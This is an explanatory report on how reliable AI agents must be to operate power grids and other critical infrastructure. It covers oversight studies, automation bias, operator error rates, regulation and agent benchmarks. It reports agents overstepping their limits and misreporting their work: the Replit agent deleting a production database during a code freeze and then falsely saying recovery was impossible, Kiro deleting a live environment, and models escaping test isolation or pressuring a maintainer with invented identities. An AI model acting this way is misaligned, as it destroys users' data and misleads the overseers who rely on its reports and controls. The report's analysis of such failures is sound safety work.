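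In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied subtler errors by having 36 people each complete six programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In 71 "silent" cases, the faulty code passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants handed in the faulty code in 43 of these cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence that it met the requirements at four or five out of five. An owner therefore can't find the weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

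Skill and time both helped people fix the silent faults. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of them and beginners 17%, though those groups had only seven and six people. People who fixed a fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. The grid engineer would need nearly seven hours a day to spend even two minutes on each of 200 actions.

A better display may not help people catch more of an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants worked with the agent to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's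 assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. They often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes evidence of it in medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted work, and says its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

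There is also evidence that experts are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected it and four that didn't. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. The other four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and studies that did find bias under those conditions found much less of it. A licensed grid engineer would probably do better than the testers in the Claude Code experiment, but it is hard to say how much better. As *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, most experiments use artificial checking tasks, and researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI systems at work.

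Approving an agent's actions is hard even for experts. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a good approver has to judge every decision as an expert would, foresee side effects, and keep track of the agent's plan, its current state and what it has already done. Current interfaces do not help approvers keep all of this in mind.

### When errors become rare

*m* is fixed in the formula, but it probably rises as the agent improves. If one action in 7,300 were wrong, the grid engineer would see an error about every five weeks, after approving thousands of correct actions. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular AI users before their experiment, and one described checking the system's work until it seemed good and then becoming "mindless".

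In their experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after the agent visibly failed a task. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed one of 11. The groups are tiny, so these rates are very imprecise, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

If engineers miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, this would reduce the benefit of a better agent. Suppose a new model makes a tenth as many errors, and the engineer, now seeing hardly any, goes from missing 10% of them to missing 50%. Accidents then fall by half, although the owner might have expected them to fall by 90%. The owner could also make matters worse by giving the engineer more agents to supervise because of the new model's good record.

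However, people who step back still pay attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic data showing that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be a better use of attention for software, where people can often undo a mistake, but it works less well for a switching command that takes effect in a fraction of a second.

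An owner who wants to rely on a reviewer should measure *m* on site. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other, because it can fail through automation bias, workload, missing information or badly placed approval points. On the grid, the owner could slip known wrong actions into the approval queue, block them from reaching the switches, and count how many the engineer approves. At a few test actions a week, a decent estimate would take months, but waiting for real errors would take much longer.

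### How often do operators themselves make mistakes?

Nuclear researchers have measured this in detail. They recorded licensed crews in South Korea during training on full-scale simulators of the APR-1400, a reactor with a digital control room, and compared the crews' actions with what the procedures required. The figures below come from *Findings from APR1400 Human Reliability Data Analysis*, by Kim, Park and Presley.

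| Task | Error rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a step in a procedure | 0.08% | 3.1 |
| Checking alarms, indicators and readings | 0.12% | 2.9 |
| Simple operation, such as closing a valve | 0.5% | 2.3 |
| Moving from one procedure step to another | 2.2% | 1.7 |
| Continuous control, such as cooling the reactor with bypass valves | 3.4% | 1.5 |

The second row comes from a raw count of 27 errors in 22,792 checks, and the other rows are estimated base rates. For the two kinds of hands-on work, the raw error rates are higher than the estimates. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) lists 37 errors in 2,762 simple operations (1.3%) and 29 in 556 continuous ones (5.2%).

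These crews were dealing with simulated leaks, ruptured tubes and power failures, so they would presumably make fewer errors on an ordinary day. But the researchers counted a deviation as an error only if it made the plant less safe, so opening the wrong screen and quickly correcting the mistake did not count.

The same recordings show how often crews corrected their errors, whether the operator or a colleague noticed them. In the digital control rooms, Park and colleagues report that crews failed to correct 12 of 27 errors in gathering information (44%), 106 of 146 in planning and giving instructions (73%) and 67 of 77 in operating equipment (87%). These shares are much higher than the 10% in the grid example, even though the crews were trained professionals working as a team. Over a whole shift, the shares would probably be lower. As Kim and colleagues explain, most recordings lasted 3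 to 40 minutes, which left little time for a later procedure step, a safety adviser or the next shift to find the mistake.

Park and colleagues also used a simplified reactor simulator to study how automation affects the people working with it. Students were about four times as likely to make an error on start-up tasks that involved automatic control as on manual ones. Many of them set the automatic system to raise the power and then stopped watching the core temperature, which could trip the reactor. The effect was statistically weak, and licensed operators showed no significant difference between the two kinds of task.

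### Is it enough to beat a human operator?

These error rates suggest an objection to requiring three to five nines. If society accepts a licensed operator who gets one valve in 200 wrong, an agent that gets one in 1,000 wrong is an improvement, and insisting on one in 100,000 would keep the worse performer in charge. Human review can also make the result worse. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

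Perfection is the wrong standard for an agent, but so is a person's error rate per action, because replacing a person with an agent also changes every other term in the formula.

Agents act more often than human operators, so they can make more errors in total even when they are more accurate. An operator who performs 7,300 switching operations a year and gets one in 200 wrong makes about 37 errors. An agent that performs 73,000 a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong makes 73.

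AI agents also act faster than people, which leaves less time for anyone to notice a mistake. Anthropic describes an incident in which an automated check stopped Claude after it had tried to shut down processes on roughly two thousand groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed large training jobs. A person typing commands one at a time would have given colleagues longer to intervene.

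Errors by copies of the same model are likely to coincide. A storm might put 20 substations into the same unusual state, with a one-in-10,000 chance of a wrong operation at each. If 20 engineers make their mistakes independently, the chance that two or more go wrong is about two in a million. If 20 copies of one agent all respond in the same way, the chance that all 20 go wrong at once is one in 10,000. Grid operators generally plan for the loss of any single large component, and losing 20 would far exceed that. However, a developer who finds a shared fault can correct it in every copy, whereas each new engineer has to learn the same lesson.

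Human reviewers and automated checkers can also miss the same problems. In the Claude Code experiment, the automated classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Human testers stopped six of those 116 (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier caught. An owner who assumed that the two checks were independent would have overestimated how many additional commands the human would stop.

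Finally, plants have spent decades building protections against human mistakes. Operators have licences, written procedures and colleagues, and at the end of the shift someone with a fresh view takes over. Much of this doesn't help with an agent, because a new copy of the same model doesn't bring a fresh view and a colleague can't overhear that the agent is about to do the wrong thing. Operators are also a protection themselves, since they notice faulty sensors and odd noises that no procedure mentions.

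The human record is still useful as a guide to *F*, the number of accidents people already live with. Suppose that colleagues and procedures miss one in ten of the errors made by the engineers who carry out those 7,300 operations a year, and that one missed error in 100 causes a blackout. The engineers would then black out the city about once in 27 years. An unsupervised agent that carries out 73,000 operations a year on the same grid would match that record only if it got no more than one in 20,000 wrong, which is 4.3 nines of reliability. It would have to be 100 times as reliable per action as the engineers, with one factor of ten because it acts ten times as often and another because nobody checks its work. If the owner limited it to 7,300 operations a year, it would need to be only ten times as reliable.

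## What do AI agents do in critical infrastructure today, and what do the rules allow?

The grid-switching agent in the last section was hypothetical, and there are few public examples of anything like it. Most AI that adjusts plant equipment without human approval is older machine learning built for one narrow task. Agents built on language models are used mainly for office work and software, including the software behind large cloud services, where at least one has been involved in an outage. Cybersecurity agencies advise owners to keep language models out of safety decisions, but they don't say how reliable a model would have to be for that advice to change.

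### Older controllers and language-model agents

A machine-learning controller reads a fixed list of sensor values and returns a number, such as a valve position. Its engineers know every kind of input it receives and can limit every output, so they can specify much of what the classical definition of reliability requires. By contrast, a language-model agent reads text and images and chooses which tools to use and in what order, and these choices may differ from one run to the next.

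Predictive machine-learning models and language models also tend to work in different parts of a site. In their guidance on operational technology, CISA and ASD's ACSC use the Purdue Model, a standard map of industrial networks with levels from 0 to 5. Levels 0 and 1 are the sensors, valves and local controllers. Levels 2 and 3 are the systems that supervise one process or the whole site, and levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. The agencies were describing common practice in December 2025, and their description doesn't prohibit operators from using language models at lower levels.

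### From advice to unattended control

Most uses the agencies list are advisory, such as early warnings that a machine is failing or recommendations on an operator's screen. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning for forecasts and for real-time recommendations when demand or generation changes. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding more AI tools of this kind, to support grid operators in real time and to speed up the studies that precede a new grid connection, as Larson reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026).

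An AI that only gives advice can still do harm. Suppose a model checks 1,000 generators, ten of which are about to fail. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones, it raises about 59 alarms, of which about 50 are false. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms distract operators and can cause unnecessary downtime, and they want owners to know how many false alarms there are relative to real faults.

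At the next level, the system drafts an action and a person carries it out or rejects it. Google started this way in its data centres, where from 2016 a machine-learning system recommended cooling settings and operators applied them. Language models could take on similar work for power grids. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a slide deck from a US national laboratory, pairs the subject with principles such as deference to expertise and reluctance to simplify, neither of which an operator would be following by approving whatever the model drafts.

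Google moved to supervised control in 2018. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient ones that met a list of safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checked those settings again before applying them, and operators could take back control at any time. Suppliers of conventional control systems also want AI to work on top of their products, as Mark Robens of Siemens Energy argues for power plants in Larson's *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (2026).

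Some older controllers come close to running unattended. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a controller trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Operators had previously set the valves by hand because conventional controllers could not control the process. The plant's owner adopted the system permanently the following year. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models that balance loads or hold equipment in a known safe state. In telecommunications, software has long adjusted antenna settings and moved traffic between masts within ranges set by the network's owner, though much of it follows fixed rules.

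Air traffic control is more cautious. NATS, which runs Britain's en-route air traffic control, has worked with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter on AI controllers that direct traffic in a digital copy of the airspace, where a wrong instruction affects no real aircraft.

These controllers show that owners will let software act alone on physical equipment when the job is narrow and the limits are fixed. They provide little evidence of how a language-model agent would perform in the same place, because the distillation controller could only set a few valves badly, while an agent could also decide to rewrite a maintenance schedule or search the web for advice.

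The clearest public cases of language-model agents changing live systems come from software companies, whose engineers often give an agent the same access they have. Government agencies describe wider use. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from five countries write that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities", a phrase that could cover anything from handling repair requests to operating a substation.

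### How far has adoption gone?

The most recent broad assessment is *Load-Bearing*, by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), published on 3 December 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *Load-Bearing* finds that US critical infrastructure increasingly relies on AI for core operations and that adoption is outpacing the ability to protect against the risks. Pendleton and colleagues write that AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare the moment to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle with.

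Two of their points directly affect the reliability calculation. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in. Staff cuts would then raise the share of errors that nobody catches, as discussed in the last section, without anyone deciding to make the agent more autonomous. They also point out that AI depends on the power, water and telecommunications that it helps to manage. A power cut could therefore disable the data centre hosting the model that operators need to restore power. Testing the model alone would never reveal this common-cause failure.

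Pendleton and colleagues recommend that federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations apply established practices for reducing the risk of new technology to AI in infrastructure. They want this done now, while systems are still cheap enough to change, and they think the present investment boom is strong enough to cover the extra cost. The argument about timing is persuasive, because control equipment often stays in service for decades and a utility that has retired its manual procedures can't quickly bring them back.

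Their claim about adoption covers AI in general, including forecasting models and older controllers. It doesn't mean that language-model agents are running power stations.

In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, Lee (2026) similarly argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to their plants. He runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, so he has an interest in the conclusion. But monitoring also matters for reliability, because an owner who doesn't record what an agent does can't count its failures. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, warned in 2024 that grid operators may understand the effects of AI-driven decisions less well as human oversight shrinks.

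### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs software for its users. In July 2025 it deleted a production database holding live data while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using the agent on an application. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, and SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that he had told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. The agent still had write access to the database.

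When Lemkin then asked about recovery, the agent wrongly told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces his later post saying that the rollback had worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), Replit afterwards separated development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and began building a mode in which the agent can only plan.

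The code freeze was an instruction to the model, and the software did not enforce it. An owner who counts such an instruction as a layer of protection is relying on the model to restrain itself. The false answer about recovery could have done more damage than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed. An operator who asked an agent how to restart a plant it had shut down would run the same risk of being misled.

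The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and several news reports repeated this. A language model's description of its own motives is weak evidence of what caused its action, and the agent's permissions explain the action better.

### Amazon, December 2025

Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about what caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports the newspaper's account, which relies on four people familiar with the matter. In that account, engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing service was down for 13 hours.

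The service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes Amazon as saying the outage affected one of its two regions in mainland China. In its public reply, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It added that computing, storage and databases kept working and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

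The two accounts are compatible on most points. Amazon explains why the environment could be deleted, and the newspaper's sources explain what deleted it. In the formula from the last section, the agent's choice counts toward *p*, the error rate, and the misconfigured access counts toward *m*, the share of errors that get past the safeguards. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have caused the same outage, but an engineer asked for a modest change would probably have hesitated before deleting a live environment. The access rules may therefore have depended on caution that the agent lacked.

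The *Financial Times* also reported a second incident, in which engineers let another Amazon agent, Q Developer, resolve an issue without intervening. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a later *Financial Times* article, reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. It also reports that some engineers were dealing with more urgent incidents each day and attributed the increase to job cuts. A rise in incidents at a company adopting agents therefore doesn't show that agents caused it.

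### Later cases

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a note about an agent that had gone beyond what its user approved. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, the agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete the user's task and could not reverse the removal. The stakes were small, but a test that checked only the final result would have missed the failure, as with the airline agent that skipped an identity check.

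Two more serious cases from 2026 happened during security testing. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the power-sector consultancy Ampyx Cyber, summarises the incident reports. In July, OpenAI's models got around the controls isolating them during internal hacking tests and ran code on the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened the isolation and paused its frontier reinforcement-learning training while it checked its safeguards. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

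Those agents were attempting hacking tasks, so the 10 in 122 figure doesn't show how often an agent would misbehave while scheduling repairs. None of these incidents involved a utility. But they weaken the common assumption that an agent on the business network can't affect the plant because a boundary separates the two. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that plants push data out to AI systems without giving those systems a standing connection back in. That precaution looks more important after agents got around isolation built by their own developers over the summer.

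### What cybersecurity agencies advise

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently and can fabricate plausible but false information. By "safety" they mean physical safety, so the warning applies to deciding whether to open a relief valve but not to deciding when to order spare parts.

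The agencies' advice on ordinary control is less strict. They ask owners to "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop, but do not ban it. They also advise owners to set thresholds at which the plant reverts to conventional automation or manual operation. Owners choose the values, and the whole document is voluntary.

The agencies are far from setting a reliability figure, as a worked example in the guidance shows. In it, a fictional company wants AI to predict failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and limits the system's data to 80% of network capacity. It sets no such figures for the accuracy of the predictions, asking only that detection be "reliable" and false alarms "rare".

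The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners went further in May 2026, in guidance specifically about agents that advises organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Cybersecurity Dive quotes their advice that a person should approve any action "where the cost of error is high", such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The deletion at Replit would have needed approval under that rule, and the one at Amazon probably would have too. Until standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility over efficiency.

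This advice is hard to reconcile with the same agencies' observation that agents already support mission-critical work. Some owners are probably ignoring the advice, and some agents probably do low-risk jobs inside important organisations.

The agencies also give an example of how a reliability target in an agent's instructions could make a system easier to attack. An agent told to maximise the system's uptime might disable security updates because installing them requires a restart.

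### What binding rules require

Neither this guidance nor the main rules for grids, reactors and the EU market set a maximum failure rate for AI agents. Existing numerical requirements, such as the safety integrity levels for a shutdown system, come from older standards for particular functions.

In North America, mandatory cybersecurity standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) cover the computer systems that matter most to the grid. They govern who has access, how utilities track vulnerabilities and how they approve changes. Ampyx Cyber, which advises utilities on these standards, identifies a gap in CIP-010, the standard for approving changes. Under CIP-010, a utility records a baseline configuration for each system and checks changes against it, but a supplier can update an AI model without altering anything in that baseline. The recommendations on an operator's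 screen may then change even though nobody at the utility has tested or approved the new model.

For reactors, the NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI sorts possible uses into levels, from AI that gives a human decision-maker some insight to AI that decides without human intervention. It sets no failure rates for these levels. Reliability claims for protection software are usually limited to four nines (99.99%), and that limit would presumably extend to AI in the same role. It would cap what a supplier could claim, but it would not establish that AI is acceptable in that role.

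The EU's AI Act, the broadest binding law, treats AI in this field as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that monitors water pressure can qualify, but a tool that forecasts demand for the billing department would not. An agent that runs the pumps is harder to classify because the Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. On that reading, the agents with the most direct control could fall outside the high-risk category, though a regulator might well reject that argument if an agent's failure endangered people.

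These obligations do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for listed uses, including critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Once the rules apply, people must be able to oversee and stop a high-risk system, and the supplier must make them aware of the danger of automation bias. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no number. The supplier's instructions for use must state the accuracy level and the metric used to measure it. European water and power companies will therefore start to receive accuracy figures for these systems, but suppliers may measure accuracy differently.

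## How reliable are current agents when they are measured?

Suppliers don't yet have to state how accurate their systems are, so the best evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically marked tasks. On the two benchmarks in the Princeton study, the best agents complete about 80% of tasks, which is less than one nine (90%). Some newer models are much more consistent from one attempt to the next, but agents still fail often on tests that resemble infrastructure work. But researchers tend to pick tasks that are hard for agents, so these scores are a poor guide to routine work.

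### How the Princeton study works

Rabanser and colleagues published the final version of their study at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. It covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 24 months. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026.

The researchers tested each model as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

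Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. In further runs, the researchers had another model rewrite the instructions as a hurried customer might type them, with abbreviations and typos. They also changed the format of the data that tools returned and gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout. To measure predictability, they asked agents after each task how confident they were that they had succeeded.

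The table shows the main measures, each scored from 0 to 1. The scores come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public scoreboard.

| Measure | How the researchers calculate it | Range over 15 agents | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks | 0.55–0.87 | 0.85 |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy with tool faults ÷ normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 |
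| Format robustness | Accuracy with changed data formats ÷ normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy with rephrased instructions ÷ normal accuracy | 0.76–0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | 0.54–0.75 | 0.54 |
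| Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0 | 0.43–0.84 | 0.81 |

An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts at a task has a *p* of 0.8 and an outcome consistency score of (0.6)², or 0.36. If it succeeds in three of five, it scores 0.04.

Measuring an agent's outcome consistency with five attempts per task slightly overstates it. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but it would average 0.2 because five attempts can't split evenly between successes and failures. Correcting for this would lower the best outcome consistency on the tracker from 0.87 to about 0.84. The study's preprint gave much lower figures because a faulty formula scored every task with mixed results as 0, and the researchers have since corrected it.

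The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness (the mean of the three ratios in the table) and predictability (the Brier score). The researchers left safety out so that good scores elsewhere would not hide rare but severe harm.

### Less than one nine

The four agents with the highest overall reliability complete between 74.6% and 80.0% of tasks, or 0.6 to 0.7 nines. An agent at 80% would have to cut its failures 200-fold to reach three nines and 20,000-fold to reach five. The agent with 74.6% accuracy has the highest overall reliability score, 0.87. That score averages different kinds of measures and can't be converted into nines.

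Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier than GAIA's open web does. If they are right, agents' reliability at a pumping station with a dozen permitted commands should be closer to their reliability on τ-bench than on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

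Fault robustness is close to the maximum, with 12 of the 15 agents at 0.95 or above, but the test was mild. In the researchers' published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten would remain after these retries, so agents would encounter a lasting fault on about 2% of calls. Nine in ten faults also produce an explicit error. The study did not test anything like a stuck sensor that keeps returning a believable number, which is among the more dangerous faults in a plant.

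Agents handled broken tools better than rephrased instructions. The most accurate agent lost a tenth of its accuracy when the wording changed. An owner could avoid some of this loss by having software write an agent's instructions in a fixed format, but the wording of operators' messages and maintenance notes would still vary.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but discrimination remains weak. The most accurate agent scores 0.54 for discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5. On τ-bench, most models' stated confidence predicted no better than chance which tasks they had completed correctly.

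The Brier scores point to the same weakness. The three most accurate agents, at 79% to 80% accuracy, have Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81. An equally accurate agent that reported 80% confidence after every task would do better, scoring about 0.83 or 0.84. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody knows an agent's success rate before testing it, but a plant owner could measure the rate once and would then learn little from asking the agent how confident it is.

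To measure safety, a language model reads the record of each attempt and looks for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. Recent models break the rules much less often than older ones, and the four agents with the highest overall reliability have safety scores of at least 0.97. Wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation.

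The severity scale limits what we can infer from this score about infrastructure. It weights a low-severity violation at 0.25 and a high-severity one at 1, so deleting a database counts only four times as much as a low-severity violation, whereas aviation uses hundredfold steps. An agent that commits a low-severity violation on 2% of tasks scores 0.995, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation on 0.5% of them.

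### Always, sometimes or never

Two other measures are common in tests that repeat each task. If an agent has the same probability *p* of completing a task on every attempt, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

is the probability that all of them do. At *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 5, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%. Pass@*k* suits work where someone can try several times and keep the best result. Pass^*k* suits a control room, where the first wrong command may already do the damage.

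A benchmark averages these values over its tasks, so pass^*k* also shows whether an agent keeps failing the same ones. Both agents in the Princeton example are 60% accurate, but the one that always fails the same tasks has a pass^5 of 60%, while the one that fails at random has 8%.

The largest repeated test of recent models comes from Microsoft and several universities. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or granting an employee access to software, and ran each task 20 times. A program then checked whether the database had changed exactly as it should.

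| Model | Average success | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same accuracy but fail very differently. An operator could test GPT-6 Astra, find most of the tasks it can't do, and give those to people. Kimi-K3, however, might either pass or fail on four tasks in five. GPT-6 Astra is also less accurate than OpenAI's older GPT-5.4, but there are far more tasks that it passes on every attempt, so a buyer who compared only average scores could choose the less suitable model.

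GPT-6 Astra's failures are consistent, so retrying a failed task rarely helps, and several copies of it would tend to fail on the same task. A perfect record over 20 attempts is weak evidence of high reliability, because an agent that fails once in 100 attempts on average would have an 82% chance of achieving it.

Some of the variation in this test comes from the simulated customer, a language model that phrases its replies differently each time. Li and colleagues used AI judges to check about 19,000 of these replies, and the judges flagged 6% for inventing or contradicting important details. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of those flags, so the simulated customer's errors probably explain a small part of the failures.

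Agents usually failed because they did not recover from a tool error, a failed lookup or an unmet condition, and sometimes they carried on as if the action had worked. This pattern accounted for 80% of failed attempts on average and 97% of GPT-6 Astra's. The Princeton study found near-perfect fault robustness, but for different errors, such as timeouts, which go away if the agent repeats the call. When a tool refuses a request because a condition is not met, the agent has to work out what it got wrong.

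Other benchmarks give higher scores and smaller gaps. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 467 tasks that involve sending requests to online services. Models solved 85% to 92% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 42% to 86% of tasks in all five (pass^5). For the strongest models, pass^5 was 2 to 4 percentage points below the average success rate, compared with 26 points for GPT-5.4 mini, one of the smaller models.

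*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has 555 tasks in customer-management software. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 85.5% of them on average and 78.2% in all three of its runs. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) requires every decision in a multi-stage analysis to be right. In three attempts at each of 48 of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 at least once and 17 every time, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved 18 at least once and 16 every time. Both models were very consistent across attempts but failed most of the tasks. Repeated-run results do not seem to be available yet for their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, or for Gemini 4.

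*APIFlow-Bench* also tests longer tasks. Models passed 93% of single tasks but 74% of chains of 20, excluding chains that no model could complete. If each link had failed independently, they would have passed only 41%. Wan and colleagues say the actual rate is higher because a model that handles the early part of a chain tends to handle the rest, and because the marking does not check every intermediate step. Assuming that steps fail independently is therefore too pessimistic, though by less than the 33-point gap suggests.

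In the same test, agents could report that they were blocked or ask for clarification, but they did so in only 7 of 219 failures on the 20-task chains. In the other 212, they submitted a wrong answer. In most of those runs, the agent left the system in the right state but reported the result wrongly. This error would be more serious in a control room than in an office, because an operator might act on the false report.

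### Tests on cloud systems and power grids

Of the areas researchers have tested in depth, cloud operations are the closest to infrastructure. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 tasks in which an agent has an hour to repair a broken business application running on a live cluster of machines. To pass, the agent must restore service while users' requests keep arriving, without damaging protected data or changing anything outside its permitted scope. The repair must also survive a restart. The best of ten model configurations passed 64.3% of attempts, or 0.45 nines.

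Attempts in this test took 68 steps on average. If steps failed independently, a 64.3% pass rate would mean the agent got 99.4% of its steps right. Completing the whole repair 99.9% of the time (three nines) would require it to get about 99.9985% of steps right. The chains in *APIFlow-Bench* show that independence is a crude assumption.

Fu and colleagues also cite tests by other teams that separate diagnosis from repair. In one, between 40% and 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. In another, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faulty databases, while the best automated system repaired 17.9%. These problems are hard for people too. The administrators' success rate is about 1.2 nines, so they would not meet a requirement of three nines (99.9%) per repair.

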